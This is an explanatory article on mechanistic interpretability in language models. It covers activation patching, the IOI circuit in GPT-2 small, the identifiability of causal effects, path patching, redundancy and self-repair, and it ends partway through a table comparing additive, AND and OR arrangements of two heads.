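# Distributed Mechanisms in Language Models and the Reliability of Causal Circuit Analysis

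## What are circuits, and what does "distributed" mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. In language models, much of this work involves looking for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that together produce one behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. To gather evidence for a circuit, researchers change one part's output while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020 and that others later extended to language models.

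Suppose a prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", goes on until seven boxes each hold an object, and ends "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple". *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested the model Llama-7B on prompts of this kind, and it completed 66% of them correctly, compared with 14% expected by chance. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder version, in which further sentences put objects into boxes, take them out or move them before the question.

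The other prompt is "After the woman drank the water". If a comma comes next, the water is what she drank, but if the next word is "was", the water is the subject of a new clause ("the water was all gone") and what she drank is unspecified. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses sentences like this because the text so far allows both readings.

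The box prompt requires the model to keep seven pairings apart, and the sentence about the water allows two structures. Researchers have found small circuits for simpler tasks, but it is much less clear that a small circuit is responsible for the model's behavior on either of these. If the computation is spread out, it is also unclear whether the usual experiments would reveal that or would return a small circuit anyway.

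### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP block.

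An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and all earlier ones to compute attention weights, which determine how much it copies from each position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks both read from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

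Since every component adds to the same stream, a later component can read what any earlier one wrote. The stream also bypasses each head, so changing one head never cuts the later layers off from the input.

Together, these components form a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has written. A circuit is a part of that graph. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Neither "sparse" nor "substantial" has an agreed threshold, and they point out that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success. The definition still needs sparsity, because without it the whole model would count as a perfect but useless account of its own behaviour. Mueller,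 Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, therefore ask for sparsity together with faithfulness to the original model, generality (the explanation holds on a wide range of inputs) and selectivity (it explains this behaviour and little else).

A circuit is also not quite the same as a mechanism, which is the procedure that leads from input to output. Two different circuits may carry out the same procedure.

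### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that shows the behaviour, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activation of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads a matched prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
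3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the other components.

This direction, clean values into a corrupted run, is denoising. Noising is the reverse: the model reads the clean prompt and one component gets its corrupted value. Write $Y$ for the output measure, $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output on the clean prompt when component $M$ has the value it takes on the corrupted one. The two effects are then

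$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). But Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for what they call the PIE.

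$Y$ is usually the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If corrupting a head in the clean run lowers it to 3, the noising effect is 1. If restoring the same head in the corrupted run raises it to 2.5, the denoising effect is 2.5. Many studies divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The gap here is 4, so the two effects become 0.25 and about 0.63.

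One head can have two such different effects because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In their toy circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since the behaviour fails without any one of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone does nothing while "Peace" is still missing, whereas restoring the neuron brings back the result of everything upstream of it. If a circuit instead has two components and either is enough, restoring either one repairs the output,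 and corrupting only one leaves the output intact. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the component's interaction, the part of its effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and another about which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds components that respond differently to the two people, but not components that register that the answer is a country, because that is true for both prompts.

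The choice of measure also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and their contributions translate more or less directly into logits. Adding 2 to a word's logit, by contrast, can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. However, the logit difference can make damage look like partial recovery, because the model usually favours the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt, and a patch that simply damages the model will lower that answer's score.

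### From single effects to a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they patch or remove everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left. This is its faithfulness. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, normalise it as follows:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{none}}}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{full}}$ is the average output of the intact model, $Y_{\text{circuit}}$ is the average when every candidate component outside the circuit has its corrupted value, and $Y_{\text{none}}$ is the average when all candidates do. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the model.

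Other studies compute faithfulness differently, so scores are hard to compare across papers. Prakash and colleagues divide the circuit's accuracy by the model's accuracy. Their circuit for the box task in Llama-7B and the whole model both get 66% right, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.0. But accuracy only measures whether the right answer comes first, so a circuit could lose much of the model's margin for the right answer on every prompt and still score 1.0.

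Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so several methods automate the search. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) goes through the graph and removes the edges whose patching changes the output least. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects instead. It multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, which gives estimates for all edges from a few runs. A variant, EAP-IG, makes the estimate more accurate by averaging the slope over several points between the original and patched values. Edge pruning uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

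The attribution methods rank components, and the researcher keeps either a chosen number from the top or all those above a chosen score. This assumes that each component's importance can be measured independently of the others. That assumption fails for the best-known circuit in a language model.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule is enough to find it: drop the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference between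 the two logits was 3.56.

Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts from the same sentence templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. They knocked out a head by replacing its activation with its average over these prompts, which removes the information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. They also introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen target. This let them find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

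Read forwards, the circuit begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads supply much the same information by a detour. Previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and the induction heads at the second "John" find that word. (Elsewhere induction heads continue repeated sequences: after A B … A they raise the score of B. In this circuit their output serves as a signal that "John" is a repeat, and as a pointer to where he first appeared.)

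The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring this information to the end of the sentence. They are active at the last word, attend to the second "John", and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". They transmit both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and position has the larger effect. The name movers then put an average of 59% of their attention on the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

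The last two groups in the circuit are negative name movers and backup name movers. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, whereas name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would avoid a high loss when it is wrong. Backup name movers normally do little copying, but they copy the right name when the regular name movers are disabled. The circuit has 26 heads in all: three name movers, eight backups, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads.

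This is good evidence that a mechanism can be concentrated. The circuit uses 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position, yet it achieves 87% of the full model's performance, with a logit difference only 0.46 lower. If the model works by detecting repeated names, as the circuit suggests, a prompt that repeats "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence with a second "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead did not hurt performance.

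The 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. The experiments left the MLP blocks intact throughout, and the model can't do the task if all MLP blocks after the first are knocked out. Simpler experiments recover much less of the mechanism. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. Results also depend on the corrupted prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an induction head that has the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, but is not in the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names.

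### Four senses of "distributed"

A mechanism is distributed when no small, fixed set of components carries it out alone. People use the word for at least four different situations. One model can show all of them at once, but circuit analysis can go wrong at a different point in each, and each calls for different experiments.

A behaviour is most plainly distributed when many components each contribute a little. Suppose forty heads each add 0.1 to a logit difference of 4. Corrupting any one of them reduces the difference by 2.5%, so a researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 5% will end up with an empty circuit, although the forty heads together produce the whole difference. Real models are less extreme, but Heimersheim and Nanda observe that many components generally contribute to a model's performance and no single one is decisive. Even in the IOI circuit, some heads contribute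 only a little above 1% of the logit difference in the test meant to reveal their contribution. The box circuit in Llama-7B has 72 heads, which is hard to call small, but the behaviour is still far from evenly spread across heads. Random sets with the same number of heads at the same positions had an accuracy of about zero. If the effects decrease gradually from one component to the next, there is no clear place to stop adding components, and the size of the circuit reflects the researcher's threshold as much as anything in the model.

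With redundancy, by contrast, individual effects can be large and still not show up. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they knocked out all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup name movers took over. They guess that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards robustness to missing parts.

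In the simplest case, a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. Corrupting a component in one changes nothing, so noising reveals neither. Each circuit is also perfectly faithful, so a researcher who has found one has no reason to look for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. They searched for the sets of heads that made the two differ most and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so by their own standard the IOI circuit is faithful but incomplete.

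Several mechanisms can also be active at once. Unlike backups, which normally contribute little, these all contribute to the same answer on an ordinary prompt. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three ways in which models look up an entity in a list, and built pairs of prompts to tell them apart. In one pair, the original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The other prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They patched the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first. After this patch, each of the three mechanisms would produce a different answer.

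- If the patched vector holds a position (the second pair in the list), the answer is "jam". They call this the positional mechanism.
- If it holds the name in the question (Ann), the answer is "ale", which is what Ann goes with in the original prompt. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it holds a pointer to the answer itself (pie), the answer is "pie". This is the reflexive mechanism.

All three influence the models' answers, and the influence of each depends on the entity's position in the list. This is visible only with the mismatched lists, because the three mechanisms give the same answer on a normal prompt. Something similar may be true of the sentence about the water. Hanna and Mueller found that most of the active features in such sentences favour one reading, but some favour the other at the same time. A circuit averaged over many prompts will blend such mechanisms and may describe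 none of them correctly.

The fourth situation concerns how a model stores a value, and it is the oldest use of the word: Barez and colleagues date it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts represented across many units. A model may encode a variable as a direction in the space of activations, so that no neuron stands for it alone. Say two neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ together hold two variables $v$ and $w$:

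$$n_1 = 0.6v - 0.8w, \qquad n_2 = 0.8v + 0.6w$$

A later component can recover $v$ exactly, as $0.6n_1 + 0.8n_2$. Now suppose $v$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt while $w$ is unchanged, and a researcher patches $n_1$ alone. The later component still reads 64% of $v$, so $n_1$ seems only moderately important. The patch also disturbs $w$. A component that reads $w$, as $-0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2$, now gets $w + 0.48v$, although $w$ was the same in both prompts. Patching more neurons one at a time doesn't help, because $v$ lies along a direction that spans both neurons. The researcher has to find that direction and patch along it, as methods such as distributed alignment search try to do. This isn't evidence against a small circuit of heads, because a head's output is a vector with many entries, and a variable spread over all of them can still pass through that one head.

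## What exactly cannot be identified?

Researchers sometimes borrow a term from statistics and call a component's effect, or the circuit behind a behaviour, "unidentifiable". In medicine and social science, an effect is often unidentifiable because nobody can run the experiment that would reveal it. Researchers can usually run that experiment on a neural network. If something about the network still seems unidentifiable, it is probably because the question has more than one exact answer or because several explanations fit all the experimental results.

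The formal definition is the same in both cases. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a quantity identifiable from data if all causal models with the same graph that produce those data give it the same value. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models with that graph that produce the same data but give the quantity different values.

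### Effects that no experiment reveals

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses the example of knee replacement. Surgery may improve a patient's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. To find out how much of the benefit comes through walking speed, one would compare the patient's quality of life after surgery with what it would be after surgery if they walked at the speed they would have had without it. If $a$ is surgery, $a'$ is no surgery, $M$ is walking speed and $Y$ is quality of life, the second quantity is $Y(a, M(a'))$, and the difference is the natural indirect effect. This is the same formula as the noising effect. But no patient both has surgery and goes without it, so nobody ever observes $Y(a, M(a'))$.

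Statisticians usually get around this with an assumption called cross-world independence. It states that the speed a patient would have without surgery carries no information about how well they would live with surgery at any given speed $m$. If this holds, and nothing else confounds the comparison, then

$$E[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid a, m]\, P(m \mid a')$$

The first factor comes from patients who had the operation and the second from patients who did not. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure the assumption, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls it the most controversial of the independence assumptions involved.

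The assumption can also fail without any visible sign. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows walking in people with natural knees and worsens scarring in people who have surgery. An artificial joint removes the gene's effect on walking, so the gene causes no confounding within either group. But it still links one group's walking speed to the other group's quality of life. In one of their worst simulated cases, the true direct effect (the part that bypasses walking speed) was −0.055, and the formula gave −0.017. Without the assumption, any value from −0.424 to 0.566 was consistent with the data.

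To check the assumption, researchers would need what Andrews and Didelez, following earlier work, call a "crossover trial without carryover effects". They would observe a person under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other condition. This is easy with a language model, because its weights stay the same between runs and the same prompt produces the same activations, apart from rounding. A noising run therefore gives $Y(a, M(a'))$ directly, without an independence assumption. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, likewise treat a component's effect as identifiable once the input and its corruption are fixed.

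### The recanting witness

In human studies, causal effects are harder to identify when there are several mediators (variables that carry part of the effect). Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if each patient received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. We would have to use two values of pneumonia for the same patient at once, the value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

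Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it behaves one way along one path and differently along another. They prove that the effect then cannot be identified, even from the results of every possible experiment. In a version of their counterexample recast in terms of pneumonia, a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT, and two thirds get it with AZT. AZT might cause pneumonia in one third of patients and make no difference to the rest, or it might cause pneumonia in two thirds and prevent it in the remaining third. Every trial would find the same rates in both cases, but the effect along the chosen paths depends on which is true. In the worked version of their proof, the probability of the outcome is 1 under one model and 5/6 under the other.

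Many real studies have this structure. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) considers splitting the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure into a part through body mass index and a part through the enzyme GGT. If body mass index also affects GGT, cross-world independence fails for GGT. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2019) notes that this assumption fails whenever one mediator affects another.

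The usual alternative is an interventional effect. Researchers imagine giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from those that similar people have under the other condition, instead of the value that person would have had under it. A randomised trial could do this. Rubinstein, Branson and Kennedy (2023), in *Heterogeneous interventional effects with multiple mediators*, cite an estimate that the gap in breast-cancer survival between richer and poorer women would halve if poorer women had the same distribution of screening and treatment as richer women. But they add that it is unclear how such effects relate to mechanisms within individuals. Drawing each mediator separately also breaks the dependence between mediators, so the separate effects need not sum to the joint effect. Loh and colleagues add a term for the difference.

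Circuit researchers don't need this substitute, since they can give each component the exact value it has on the other prompt. They can still draw replacement values from randomly selected prompts, but then they are answering a different question.

### Changing single connections

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the recanting-witness structure always arises for every component of a transformer, because the residual stream bypasses each one. To isolate the effect through a head, the stream would have to carry clean information into the head and corrupted information around it.

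That would rule out an answer for patients, but in a network it describes an ordinary denoising run, in which the head has its clean value and everything that bypasses it has its corrupted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues themselves prove that denoising computes the effect along the paths through the head. The bypass therefore does not make the effect unknowable, though it is the reason noising and denoising can disagree.

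Patching a head changes its contribution to the input of every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit, isolates a single connection between two heads. They change the sending head, freeze the other heads at their original values, and record the input the receiving head would get. They then run the model again with only that input replaced. This excludes every route between the two that passes through another attention head.

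Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes. They copy each shared part of the computation until every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream computes

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

After copying, this becomes

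$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting $x_3$ to the corrupted prompt and the other three to the clean prompt tests only the route through both layers. The first layer now has a corrupted value on one route and a clean value on another, which the recanting witness made impossible in the AZT example. A related idea in statistics, separable effects, requires a treatment whose two parts act through different routes and could, at least in principle, be administered separately. In a network, researchers can create the separate parts by copying.

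Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with only attention heads. They split the account into three claims about which routes supply the induction heads' queries, keys and values. On their scale, an account scores 0% if it is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The three claims scored between 49% and 64% separately but only 28% together, so the standard account was incomplete. Adding routes through first-layer heads, including those that attend to their own position, raised the combined score to 49%.

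The remaining difficulty is partly the amount of computation. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and nearly $10^{17}$ routes over 12 layers, without counting token positions. The researcher also has to choose the corrupted input, and different choices can give different results, although each result is exact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list a different prompt, an altered version of the same prompt, an average and zeros as options, and by default they use the same replacement input for all the routes they consider unimportant.

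### From one patch to a division of credit

Researchers may use a circuit study to find the effect of one patch, each component's relative contribution to a behavior, the circuit for a task, or an explanation of how the model does the task. The evidence determines some of these much more conclusively than others.

The effect of one intervention on one prompt can be identified. Once the researcher has specified the prompt, the components, their replacement values and the output measure, a single run measures the effect. Attribution methods such as EAP only estimate it, but anyone can check the estimate by running the intervention.

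Dividing credit among components is a different problem because it depends on what "credit" should mean. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when two heads both have their clean values and 0 in every other case. Noising each head separately gives it an effect of 4, so the effects add up to 8, twice the total. Denoising each head separately gives it an effect of 0. If the researcher restores the heads one after the other, the second gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each head 2. These methods disagree even though we know the output for all four combinations of clean and corrupted values, so more experiments would not help.

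The same thing happens in statistics. Loh and colleagues define the effects of separate mediators by shifting them one at a time, so they repeat the analysis with the mediators in different orders to see how much the answer changes. All these conventions agree if the contributions add, but they give different answers when there is interaction.

### The circuit for a whole task

The circuit for a whole task depends on the prompts, the corruption, the output measure and the threshold. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG and related methods can vary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than tasks. In Greater-Than, the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt.

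They first resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in either one (the Jaccard index). The average index was 0.561, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

| What changed | Average overlap between circuits |
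|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.561 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Oddly, new datasets changed the circuits less than resampling an old one did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust. However, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, so the last figure covers fewer tasks and is not fully comparable with the others. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

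Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. Seven configurations were tried on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and each resulting circuit was compared with the median one. On IOI the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge.

The IOI case is weak evidence, since all seven circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Greater-Than provides stronger evidence. Six of the seven configurations produced circuits with nearly the same error, 19% to 20%, but their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. At the lowest overlap, a circuit with 10 edges shared three of them with a circuit of 28.

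Some of this variation is real. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects of single edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. More prompts and better estimates would reduce sampling and estimation error, but researchers would still have to choose how to corrupt the prompts. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings, the circuit changed with the amount they added.

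Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. Their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their other edges vary. With all the choices fixed and enough prompts, the procedure should converge on one circuit, barring ties, but that circuit would depend on those choices as well as on the model.

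### The explanation behind the circuit

An explanation goes further than a circuit because it includes claims about what the components compute. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

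| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Changing the activations on one prompt would have produced a refusal | The change matters for that prompt | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

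Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung of the causal ladder and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too strict for counterfactuals about raw activations. If a researcher ablates a head on one prompt and the answer changes, that run shows what the ablation does to that answer, and the network specifies everything else. Counterfactuals about concepts are still hard to verify. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had represented a request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations represent harmfulness.

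In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the mismatch between claims and methods to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. A common example is calling a set of components "the circuit" when patching has shown only that changing them affects the output.

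Even good interventional evidence may be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot separate. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until they are tested with a magnet. For the IOI task, one explanation might be that the model outputs the name that occurs once, and another that it outputs the name that occurs least often. The two rules agree on every standard IOI prompt, and patching between such prompts changes both variables together. A prompt with "Mary" twice and "John" three times would separate them, since the first rule gives no answer and the second gives "Mary".

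## Why do single-component tests miss joint effects?

Suppose two children throw rocks at a glass bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. If just one child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken. So if we look for the cause by asking what would have happened without each throw, we must conclude that neither child broke the bottle.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example of what philosophers call overdetermination to show a weakness in how researchers study neural networks. Researchers use noising to test whether the output changes when they disrupt a component. If several components are each enough to produce the output, disrupting any one of them alone doesn't change it, so the test misses all of them.

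In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. Mueller's example from language models is the IOI circuit, whose backup name movers do little until researchers disable the regular ones. Mueller expects ablation to find the main component and miss the backup. This requires the backup to make up for only part of the loss, because a perfect backup would hide the main component too.

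Mueller concedes that when several components of a neural network push towards the same output, their effects tend to add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. By 2024, researchers had documented preemption in large language models, but nobody had yet shown a set of components that overdetermine an output, where each would be enough to produce it alone. Models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, and researchers who test one component at a time would then keep missing the same kinds.

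### Self-repair

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often compensate for some of the damage. This is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything after it held fixed. The total effect is how far ablating the layer lowers that logit when later layers can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also removes an input that later layers use.

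Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. In one example, ablating the heads of layer 18 raised the contribution of those in layer 20. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. After ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout produces backups, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation.

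If later layers restore 70% of what a component contributes directly, ablating the component reveals only the other 30%. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this enough to notice an important component. For a less important one, the measured effect could easily fall below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore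 can't correct ablation scores by multiplying them all by the same factor.

Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from another component taking over. Before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the vector shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

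Words like "backup" and "repair" also suggest that components detect damage and step in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict, which is a remarkably concentrated mechanism. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to the value they take on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much other units, mostly later ones, contributed to the verdict. For a unit $r$, the result was close to a straight line:

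$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A straight line means that the unit responds in proportion to the core signal throughout, whereas a unit that switched on after damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the unit works against the verdict in the normal run (−0.3) but supports it at the midpoint (0.2). Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Under ablation, it looks like a rescuer only because its usual opposition has weakened.

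Of the 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. However, the main experiments cover a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be quite different for other tasks or units.

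If a later component responds in exact proportion to an earlier one, the earlier component's ablation score isn't misleading. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit, which causes a later head to subtract 1. The first head's net contribution is 1, and both noising and denoising give 1. Its direct effect of 2 would be misleading, because it leaves out the later head's response.

Other evidence suggests that counterweights and backups exist side by side. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, the backup heads contributed more and more, while the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less and less. A second experiment removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads' contribution then barely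 changed or fell slightly, so a direct connection can't explain their response to full removal.

Later layers also cancel some of what earlier layers write even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the one from the layer just before it. This pattern emerges during pretraining. It does not occur in GPT-2, however, so it can't cause the backups in the IOI circuit.

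### From two heads to ten

Suppose the output is 1 when two heads have their clean values and 0 when they have their corrupted values. The heads could be producing this in several ways:

| Arrangement | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each head adds 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 each | 1 |
| AND: the output needs both | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each | 1 |
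| OR: either is enough | 0 each | 1 each | −1 each | 1 |
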